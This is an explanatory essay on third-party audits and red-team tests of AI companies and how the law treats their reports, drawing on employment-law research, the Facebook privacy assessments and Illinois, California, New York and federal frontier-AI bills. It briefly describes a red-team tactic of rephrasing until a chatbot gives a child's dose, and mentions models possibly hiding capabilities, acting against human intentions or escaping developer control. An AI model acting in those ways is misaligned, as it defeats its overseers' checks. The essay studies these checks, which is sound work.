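# Independent audits and red-team tests of AI companies: legal safeguard or liability shield

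## Audits, red-team tests and legal liability: the basic terms

An audit of an AI company is a structured check of its systems, records or practices against stated criteria, and ends in a report. In a red-team test, testers try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. Both produce documents that a regulator may later request, an injured user's lawyer may demand, and the company may present in its own defense.

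Lawmakers have begun to build on such checks. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and a California bill, SB 813, raised the question of how much a clean audit should count in court. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, describes calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates. It also warns that assessors still find it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what they intend to.

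Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legal definitions of these companies are usually based on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer typically has a safety framework, a document describing how it will assess and reduce severe risks. The statutory term is "frontier AI framework".

### Four kinds of check

People in the field use these terms loosely. Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and so expect things from an exercise that it could never deliver. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the clearest definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies.

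Verification, in their usage, means confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, the US Justice Department's 2022 settlement of a housing-discrimination case against Meta required the company to hire an outside reviewer. The reviewer had to verify Meta's quarterly reports on its ad delivery system against metrics the two sides had negotiated.

Evaluation is broader, covering any measurement or analysis of a system or the organization that runs it. An evaluator doesn't need to start from a company's claim. Gender Shades, for instance, measured how often commercial face-analysis systems misjudged a person's gender and compared the error rates across groups defined by gender and skin tone. The researchers credit the study with pushing three large providers to narrow the gaps.

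An audit is a formal process that may use both. A qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. For example, HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from video interviews, and the auditing firm ORCAA checked whether the company's claims about algorithmic bias were accurate.

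A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own safety framework says. An adequacy assessment judges whether the company's measures are good enough, whatever the framework promises. If a framework promises one test of medical advice a year, a compliance auditor checks that the company ran the test, while an adequacy assessor judges whether one a year is enough. A company can therefore pass a compliance audit even if its safety measures are inadequate.

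Red-teaming is adversarial testing. A tester might pose as a parent who has only adult painkillers in the house, insist that the doctor's office is closed, and keep rephrasing the question until the chatbot names a dose for a small child. Bogen separates two aims: to discover unforeseen harms, a company needs a wide mix of testers who are free to choose their approach, but to find out whether a particular safeguard works, it does better with specialists and a fixed protocol. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red-teaming as one part of a larger testing program and recommends that red-teamers also look at what emerges over sustained use, which a single exchange with a chatbot will not show.

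Under some proposals, an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates, would assess AI systems or developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that an IVO's finding should apply to a defined service and its conditions of use, not to a developer or brand in general. For example, an employer might use the same model to screen applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an IVO.

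### Who does the testing

A company's own staff carry out internal testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the risk of its Claude models acting against human intentions is low, and sets out limitations, such as the possibility that the models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. Staff have the best access to the system and the people who built it, but they also answer to the company. Bogen cites research in which companies often failed to act on bad results from their own evaluations, and points out that a company free to design its own tests may pick the ones likely to go well.

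Commissioned testing is done by outsiders under an agreement with the company, usually for a fee. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed parts of the Anthropic report under two different sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic shared extensive further data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been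 low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A reviewer who depends on the company for access can therefore still disagree with it in public. It is less clear how much weight that deserves, and Bogen notes that METR itself has said its earlier work with AI labs should not count as meaningful oversight.

Fully independent testers need no permission from the company and have no obligations to it. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, within weeks of its launch in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how they wrote 60 clinical scenarios across 21 specialties and three physicians determined the urgency of each. The team ran every scenario under 16 conditions, varying factors such as the patient's race or lack of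 insurance, for a total of 960 interactions. The tool handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well. But it under-triaged 52% of the cases that physicians judged to be true emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. For some patients with impending respiratory failure, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

That percentage describes a set of constructed cases at one moment, not the share of real users whom the tool misdirects. A company might still prefer to learn such a result in private. The study also shows a drawback of independent testing. Outsiders can usually test only what the public can use, so people are already relying on a tool by the time it is tested. OpenAI had reported about 40 million daily users within weeks of the release.

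Sources define "third party" differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls in-house evaluators first parties, contracted ones second parties and independent ones third parties. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more broadly, for an outsider without a stake in the company, even one the company pays. A "third-party audit" may therefore be one that the company commissioned.

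### How a company comes to answer for harm

AI companies have no general exemption from ordinary law. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), quotes four federal bodies as saying that "existing legal authorities apply" to automated systems. Under American law, a company can be held liable for harm in several ways.

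Negligence is the most familiar basis for liability. The injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. Reasonable care means roughly what a sensible company would have done in the same position, given what it knew or ought to have known. An audit or red-team report can establish what the company knew.

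Product liability focuses on whether a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings made it unreasonably dangerous, rather than on the company's conduct. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In design cases, however, many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about conduct. How far these rules apply to chatbots remains contested.

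A regulator or a state attorney general can also act without waiting for a private lawsuit. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reported that the states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations. The suits rest on state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Individuals also sue over the same kind of harm. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a lawsuit in which OpenAI is accused of practicing medicine without a license and failing to safeguard people who ask about their health. A court still has to test these allegations.

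Much of that testing depends on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery matters more than usual with AI because, as NTIA observes, people may struggle to prove or even recognize that an AI system led to their injury. Audit records can provide the missing evidence. But Bogen writes that legal advisers may resist putting internal assessments in writing, for fear that an investigator will demand them later.

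### What the law can do with a report

Without a special rule, a judge or jury decides how much weight to give an audit report, as with any other evidence. The report can help or hurt the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a favorable audit could help clear a company that behaved responsibly. A legislature can instead set an audit's legal effect in advance.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court must accept unless the other side disproves it. For example, a statute might require courts to presume that a company with a clean audit took reasonable care. An injured user already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption matters mainly when the evidence is thin or the statute requires unusually strong proof to overcome it.

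An affirmative defense lets the company avoid liability by proving certain facts, even if the user has proved everything their claim requires. The company bears the burden of proof and might have to show that it held a valid certificate and complied with the certificate's terms.

A safe harbor protects someone from legal action if they meet stated conditions. A safe harbor for companies limits what injured people can recover, while one for testers protects people such as a researcher whom a company might otherwise sue for breaking its terms of use. In comments to NTIA on the subject, some people doubted that companies should have this protection for harm from their systems, and a number wanted it for researchers and perhaps for some auditors.

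Privilege lets a party withhold certain communications and documents from opponents and courts. It covers confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice and, within limits, material that a party prepares for an expected lawsuit. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a company that describes a chatbot's dangers in a memo to its lawyer may be able to withhold the memo, but not the facts in it.

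A "liability shield" is any rule or practice that reduces a company's legal exposure for harm because the company has been audited. A shield can reward real care, but it also raises the worry of audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a harmful or unlawful practice look acceptable. The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned NTIA of a related practice, "liability-washing", in which a company seeks an outside audit with the ulterior aim of evading liability.

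### One finding, two paths

In this invented example, a company runs a chatbot that many people ask about their health. In March a red team of six, two of them nurses, tests a planned update. The testers casually describe heart attack symptoms and add that they would rather not go to the hospital. In 30 of 200 conversations the chatbot tells them to rest and see how they feel in the morning. The team reports this in writing, attaches the transcripts and advises against release. The company releases the update on April 1 anyway. On April 10 a user with chest pain follows the chatbot's advice, stays home and suffers lasting heart damage.

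Suppose first that the law requires the testers to tell a regulator about any danger to life they find. The regulator reads the transcripts, orders a repair by mid-May and has the team rerun all 200 conversations on the new version. The injured user's lawyer obtains the report in discovery. It shows that the company knew of the danger before April 10 and that the failure was part of a pattern, which makes it harder to blame on one user's odd phrasing. Even with the report, the lawyer still has to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage to the user's heart. If the company had held back the update in March, the same report would have been good evidence of its care.

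The same chatbot could be tested under a different arrangement. The company's outside law firm hires the red team, and the contract sends the report to the firm to help it advise on legal risk. The report stays in the firm's file, and nothing obliges the company to repair the chatbot. The company separately pays an auditor to check whether it has a written procedure for testing health answers and whether staff followed it. The red-team exercise proves that they did, so the auditor issues a clean two-page summary. When the user sues, the firm claims privilege over the red-team report and the company shows the court the summary. If the state attaches a presumption of reasonable care to a clean audit, the user must overcome that presumption without the document most likely to do so.

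Nobody has lied in this version, and every sentence of the summary is true. The user may still be able to get evidence. A judge might reject the privilege claim because the company would have run the test for ordinary business reasons, with or without lawyers. An expert could also repeat the conversations, provided the company has not changed the model since. Either course takes money and time that an injured person may not have. There is also a case for some secrecy, because a company that expects every bad result to be used in court may test less or write less down.

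What separates the two outcomes is a handful of design choices, most of which somebody made before the first tester typed a word.

| Design choice | Leads toward the regulator and the repair | Leads toward the lawyer's file |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The auditor asks whether the health answers are safe | The auditor asks whether a procedure exists |
| Payment | The auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the company | The company picks the auditor and can drop it next year |
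| Access | The auditor sees the red-team report and transcripts | The auditor sees what the company selects |
| Testing | Skilled testers try the version that users will get | Testers try an easier version, or only easy questions |
| Legal effect | A court weighs the audit with the other evidence | A clean audit creates a presumption or a defense |
| Secrecy | Serious findings must go to a regulator | The full report stays privileged and only a summary circulates |
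| Auditor liability | A careless auditor risks a lawsuit or loss of its license | A careless auditor risks nothing |
| Follow-up | Someone must repair the fault and test again | The process ends with the report |

Good criteria achieve little if the auditor has to take the company's word for the facts, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit's access and methods justify. Legal effect probably has the widest influence on the other choices, because the more a clean report helps a company in court, the more the company gains from a narrow question and a compliant auditor. A presumption may still serve the public if the audit behind it would have caught the 30 conversations.

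## How an audit can protect the company instead of the public

Courts have long dealt with companies that offer their own procedures as proof of good conduct. The best-studied example is American employment law, where employers facing discrimination claims have relied on complaint offices, written policies and formal evaluations. Most of these were internal procedures rather than outside audits, but judges had to decide what the existence of a check proved, much as they would with an AI audit.

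### From a vague law to a standard procedure

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the leading theory of how such procedures gain legal weight. In this theory, which she called "legal endogeneity", a law gets part of its meaning from the organizations it regulates. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes the process.

The civil rights statutes were ambiguous because they banned discrimination at work without specifying which procedures employers should adopt. To show that they took the law seriously, some employers created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal systems of discipline. Others copied them, and within a few decades these structures were widely accepted.

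A procedure doesn't necessarily affect decisions. Some employers appointed compliance managers but gave them no real authority. Others introduced formal performance evaluations and failed to notice when managers used them to cover up discrimination. Researchers call such policies "decoupled" from everyday practice.

Lawyers then assured employers that compliance procedures would protect them, and later made the same argument to judges. Most federal judges had held leadership roles in organizations and had represented large ones as lawyers, which may have made them more willing to see a formal procedure as a sign of fairness. As judges accepted the argument, employers had more reason to adopt the procedures, including ones that did little for employees.

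This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A personnel manager may believe in the grievance procedure, and the judge may take it as evidence that the employer is fair.

AI law starts from a similar position. "Reasonable care" has no settled meaning for a company that trains frontier models, and developers were publishing their own safety frameworks before legislators wrote such documents into law. The frameworks may still have substance, but a court deciding what a careful developer does will find that developers themselves set much of the standard.

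### What judges did in 1,024 opinions

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on federal employment cases. They searched a legal database for district and appeals court opinions from 1965 through 1999, put the roughly 51,000 results in date order and took every fiftieth. They replaced any opinion that did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim with the next one that did, which gave them 1,024 opinions. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded each opinion for 45 types of organizational structure, from antidiscrimination policies to layoff plans.

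The coders recorded whether the judge mentioned a structure, whether the judge treated it as relevant to discrimination, and whether the judge deferred to it. They counted deference only when the judge used the structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. They did not count it as deference if the judge gave the structure even minimal scrutiny, so the results probably understate how often judges took procedures on trust.

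In one 1984 case, a hospital employee claimed that he had lost his job because of his race. The appeals court pointed out that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that doing so would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had carried out a reduction in force, without asking why he was the only person to lose his job. In a New York case from 2000, the employer's harassment policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and had no guarantee against retaliation. The judge knew about these flaws but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do", relied on the procedure and ruled for the employer.

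Other judges looked more closely at how employers applied their policies. A Mississippi power company refused to promote a woman because her husband worked there, citing its policy against nepotism. The court ruled for her after finding that the company had not applied the policy to many men whose wives worked there, and that the promotion would not have violated the policy anyway. Such scrutiny can also favor the employer. Another court examined how a school district had disciplined a teacher, found that it had followed its procedure properly, and ruled for the district.

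Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Edelman and colleagues also found that judges deferred more in cases about intentional discrimination than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures and antiharassment policies directly relevant in harassment cases. In intentional discrimination cases, judges had to infer a motive that nobody could observe. Whether an AI developer took enough care is also hard to observe, particularly for a judge without technical training, and an audit report would be a convenient substitute.

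The 2015 study found that employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the same opinions. The researchers estimated the effect of deference while controlling for the year, the court, the type of claim and several characteristics of the employee. Each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a reduction of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee who otherwise had an even chance would have had about a 25% chance after the judge deferred to one structure, and about a 23% chance if the judge had instead examined the structure and found it adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer nearly as much as an approved one, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

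Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions cannot settle whether a judge decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the procedure afterward, but they doubt that this explains the whole result. The relationship held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise friendlier to employees. It also held in 450 rulings on whether to end an intentional-discrimination case before trial, a stage at which the judge must draw inferences in the employee's favor. They also cite experiments by Kaiser and her collaborators in which white people and men read descriptions of hypothetical organizations and saw those with diversity structures as fair to women and minorities, even when the facts described indicated otherwise.

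None of these checks measures how strong each employee's evidence was. An employee with good proof that a grievance procedure was a sham would probably have presented it, and the judge would then have been more likely to discuss it. So some of the opinions in which judges deferred may come from weaker cases. The two studies are good evidence that judges often don't consider whether a procedure works, but weaker evidence of how many employees lost as a result.

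### Programs that are easy to imitate

Edelman's theory holds even if everyone is sincere. The legal scholar Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, worries more about deliberate deception. Writing in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, she observed that many areas of American law reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance program. The outward signs of such a program are easy to mimic, and courts struggle to tell whether it really works, especially after the fact. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a convincing program, carry on as before and face a smaller penalty if caught.

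The federal guidelines for sentencing organizations listed minimum steps for an effective compliance program, and added that a failure to prevent the offense did not by itself prove the program ineffective. This rule is sensible because no program catches everything. But it also removes the most obvious evidence that a program has failed, so the court is left to look mainly at whether the company took the listed steps.

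Krawiec also worries about waste. She accepts that most managers want their companies to obey the law. But if the law penalizes companies for having fewer procedures than their competitors, even a well-run company has to keep adding them. A small AI developer in that position might spend money on documents for an auditor instead of on testing.

These two accounts suggest different remedies. If the trouble is mostly habit, judges can correct it by asking how a procedure works in practice, as Krieger and colleagues recommend. If the trouble is mostly a lack of information, even a diligent judge may ask and not find out, so lawmakers should hesitate to offer companies legal leniency for having a program. A good outside audit might help, because a qualified auditor with access can examine things that a judge cannot, but a poor one just gives the company something else to show the judge.

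### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, accounting professor Michael Power (1999) argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. He traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, which gave organizations' internal control systems a public role. An audit of those systems can reassure the public even if the auditor learns little about the underlying work.

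Power's most distinctive claim is that auditing changes the organization it examines. According to the London School of Economics, where he did this research, organizations introduced quantitative performance measures to make themselves "auditable", and those measures then became part of how they defined good performance. An AI developer might respond the same way. If the auditor counts completed tests, the developer has a reason to run many tests that are easy to count, and less reason to let two engineers spend a month on a strange result that fits no category.

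In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power asks why auditing keeps expanding even though academics and practitioners widely criticize it. Part of his explanation is the audit trail, which gives auditors accounts to check but also shapes the habits and outlook of the people who keep it. For example, an engineer who has documented every test for years may come to regard the documentation as the safety work itself.

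Power's argument is broader than Edelman's. It suggests that an audit could fail the public even when no court is involved, because everyone who might have looked further is satisfied. The argument is also harder to test, and it doesn't predict how often a particular audit will miss a given danger.

### What counts as audit-washing

In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy organization, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argue that inadequate audits and audits without clear standards give false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms. The paper, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, compares this "audit-washing" to greenwashing, in which a company takes credit for environmental work it hasn't done.

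Goodman and Tréhu do not reject audits. They argue that an audit can support accountability if four matters are clear:

- Who conducts it. The auditor needs defined qualifications and access to data, and internal audits need extra safeguards.
- What it covers. A model may behave well by itself and still cause harm in the setting where people use it, so the scope has to be explicit. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software, for example, compare results by sex and race but not by age or disability.
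- Why anyone is doing it. An audit against a narrow legal rule answers a different question from an audit against a broader ethical goal, and readers cannot compare the two without knowing the aim.
- How the auditor reaches a judgment. Without stated standards, nobody can tell a strict audit from a lenient one, and certification means little.

Later writers found that the field still did not meet these conditions. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, called AI audit practice "muddled and imprecise". Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warned that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing". They thought external audits were better, but doubted that industry-led efforts could provide the credible standards such audits need.

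Disclosing the four matters is necessary but probably not enough. A company could disclose that it hired a qualified firm to check a short list of controls against the company's own description of them. A careful reader would see how little that covered, but most people would hear only that the company had passed the audit.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's experience with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, came close to this. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private, then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled, and the final order in 2012 required it to run a comprehensive privacy program and have the program independently assessed, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

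Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. The order required the assessor to use generally accepted professional standards and to certify that the controls were working. But PwC based its opinion on a description of the privacy program and its controls written by Facebook's management, so it largely judged Facebook by the company's own criteria.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps gather information about users' friends, and the company later estimated that data on up to 87 million people may have reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Sharing the data with the firm broke Facebook's rules for developers. After *The Guardian* reported on the matter in December 2015, Facebook demanded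 that those involved delete the data, but it did not notify the affected users. A whistleblower and the press revealed the full scale only in March 2018.

PwC's assessment of Facebook for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the company's privacy controls had operated with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. The public version, which had many redactions, did not mention Cambridge Analytica.

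PwC may well have tested the listed controls correctly. But if one control required every developer to accept the company's data policy, an assessor could confirm that they had all clicked "accept" without learning what they did with the data afterward. *The New York Times* reported in November 2018 that PwC's first assessment had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether device makers with access to user data were following its rules. The redactions had hidden that finding from the public.

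In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order, which changed the assessment in several ways:

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | PwC relied heavily on management's description of the program | The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions |
| Task | Certify that the controls work | Also identify gaps and weaknesses in the program |
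| Control over the assessor | Facebook hired the assessor, subject to FTC approval | The FTC can also have the assessor removed |
| Reporting inside the company | No independent privacy committee on the board | The assessor reports every quarter to an independent privacy committee of the board |

The order also barred Facebook from misleading the assessor. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not meaningfully change the financial incentives behind the violations.

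The new design produced more critical findings. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order, and cited an independent assessor who had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. Meta disputed the accusation. Unlike the clean opinion of 2017, the assessor's findings gave the regulator evidence it could act on, though they don't prove that users' data became safer.

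The clean assessments did not protect Facebook from the penalty, so they were not the kind of liability shield that Edelman and Krawiec describe. Power's theory fits better because the FTC had regular, professional reports for several years that the program was working, which may have made a closer look seem unnecessary.

### When procedures change conduct

Edelman's work allows for procedures that succeed. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of her book on the subject, says it is an open question when symbolic structures might be effective. Krieger and colleagues offer part of an answer from a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little for women and minorities, and some may have harmed minorities. But agreements with the federal government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion, and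 made employers answer for meeting them, did increase the number of women and minority managers.

The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages self-auditing by reducing penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In a 2011 article, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that plants which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these plants less, and the improvement suggests that this was reasonable. However, plants that volunteer may have been improving anyway, and even a careful comparison with similar plants cannot fully rule that out.

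In an earlier article, the same two researchers studied when companies keep such promises, looking at industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Self-policing therefore seems to work best alongside inspections and to be least effective at the companies that most need to change.

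This seriously challenges the blanket claim that legal rewards for compliance programs only produce paperwork, but it doesn't justify every such reward. A plant that discloses a violation gives the regulator a specific fact to check, whereas a company that shows a court its clean audit may have disclosed nothing.

### How to recognize real compliance

The most direct evidence is a fall in the harm the procedure is meant to prevent. For the health chatbot in the earlier example, someone outside the company could write new conversations about chest pain every few months and measure how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Counting incident reports is less reliable, because a company that makes reporting easier will often receive more reports, even when its conduct is improving.

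An auditor can also look for times when the company followed the procedure against its commercial interest. If safety staff have reviewed 40 releases and never delayed one, either the releases were all fine or the staff had no power to stop them. The auditor could ask for every written objection and trace what happened next. Releases with tight deadlines would be particularly useful to examine, since the Mississippi case depended on the employer having enforced its policy only when it suited the company. Interviews can show whether employees know how to report a danger without going through the manager responsible for it, and whether those who did so still have their jobs.

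Another check is to compare the audit with what other people discovered in the same period. Journalists, users and academic researchers find faults by methods the company doesn't control. If they find a serious problem that the audit missed, the auditor should have to explain whether it was outside the audit's scope, whether the company withheld the evidence, or whether the auditor overlooked it. By this standard, the Facebook assessments were open to question by December 2015.

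Companies will adapt to any of these measures once they know about them. A developer could delay a minor release each year to have an example ready, or train its chatbot on the kinds of questions the tester used last time. Regulators can make this harder by changing the test questions and choosing without notice which releases to examine, but that requires auditors with the skill and access to do more than confirm what the company has written down.

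## What the law tells the auditor to check

PwC's clean opinion on Facebook meant little because the accountants judged the company mostly by its own description of its privacy controls. Whether an AI audit law has the same weakness depends on the criteria it sets. A clean report on a developer's compliance with its own safety framework shows that the developer kept its promises, but those promises may be too weak to prevent a disaster.

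### Illinois: an annual compliance audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

The audit applies to any "large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect substitute because a company that built an equally capable model below the computing threshold would escape the audit.

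The Act also limits which dangers count. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The health chatbot's advice to stay home with chest pain, in the earlier example, would not qualify however many users received it, so an Illinois auditor would have no reason to open the red team's report.

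Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company must hire an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

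The auditor checks whether the developer complies with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance, the use of outside assessors, and the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act requires the developer to have these thresholds but lets the developer choose them.

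A determined auditor could go somewhat further. The Act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an auditor could argue that a document with meaningless thresholds is not a framework. The ban on misleading statements might also apply to a developer that describes a risk as small when its own tests suggest otherwise. Either argument would be bold, because the Act sets no standard for an acceptable threshold.

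The lead auditor has to sign a report that contains:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible;
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
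- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts.

The item on internal controls is probably the most useful. An Illinois auditor has to find out whether the person in charge of safety can actually delay a release, rather than rely on written policies as some judges did with employers.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

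The Act caps the civil penalty at $1 million the first time a developer violates it and at $3 million for each violation after that. Violations include skipping the audit, making a misleading statement, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A framework that covers the ten subjects but sets its standards too low is not listed as a violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation. Someone injured by a model could still bring a negligence or product liability claim, because the Act leaves rights and remedies under other laws intact. The Act also gives companies no presumption or defense for a clean audit, the kind of benefit at issue in the debate over California's SB 813. An Illinois court would therefore weigh the audit report along with the other evidence.

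### How California and New York ended up without audits

California's legislature considered a similar requirement a year earlier. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, amended the bill to require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2030. Further amendments removed the requirement before the legislature passed the bill that September. The final law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but neither duty requires a minimum amount of outside checking.

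Early versions of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but the enacted law does not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as having "no analog in California or New York law". New York does require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, the same as in Illinois, while California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In New York and California, the public can read a developer's promises, but no outsider has a legal duty to check whether the developer keeps them.

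### The FRONTIER Act: two separate checks

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, and an adequacy assessment, which judges the framework itself. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft gave both tasks to the same body, an IVO. The July bill separates them and requires the adequacy assessment only for the very largest companies.

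| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Who does the check | A competent third party | A competent third party | An IVO with a federal license |
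| Question | Did the developer comply with section 10, including its own framework? | Did the developer comply with its own framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Penalty for a failure | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million per day | None for inadequacy alone |

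Section 4 of the bill, which contains the compliance audit, follows the Illinois text closely, in places word for word. The contents of the report are nearly identical. As in Illinois, developers would identify their own risk thresholds, but the Commerce Department would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

Under the adequacy assessment in Section 5, the IVO would have to identify any weakness in the developer's safeguards and recommend corrections. It would also describe its methods and anything that limited its work, such as a refusal of access. Its report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result. If the IVO concluded that a model's new capabilities made an earlier finding invalid, it would have seven days to submit a supplemental report.

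The two checks are partly linked, because after each assessment the developer would send the Commerce Department a summary of the findings, including the IVO's view of whether the developer had followed its framework. Two outsiders would therefore review the largest developers' compliance, and a disagreement between them could be informative.

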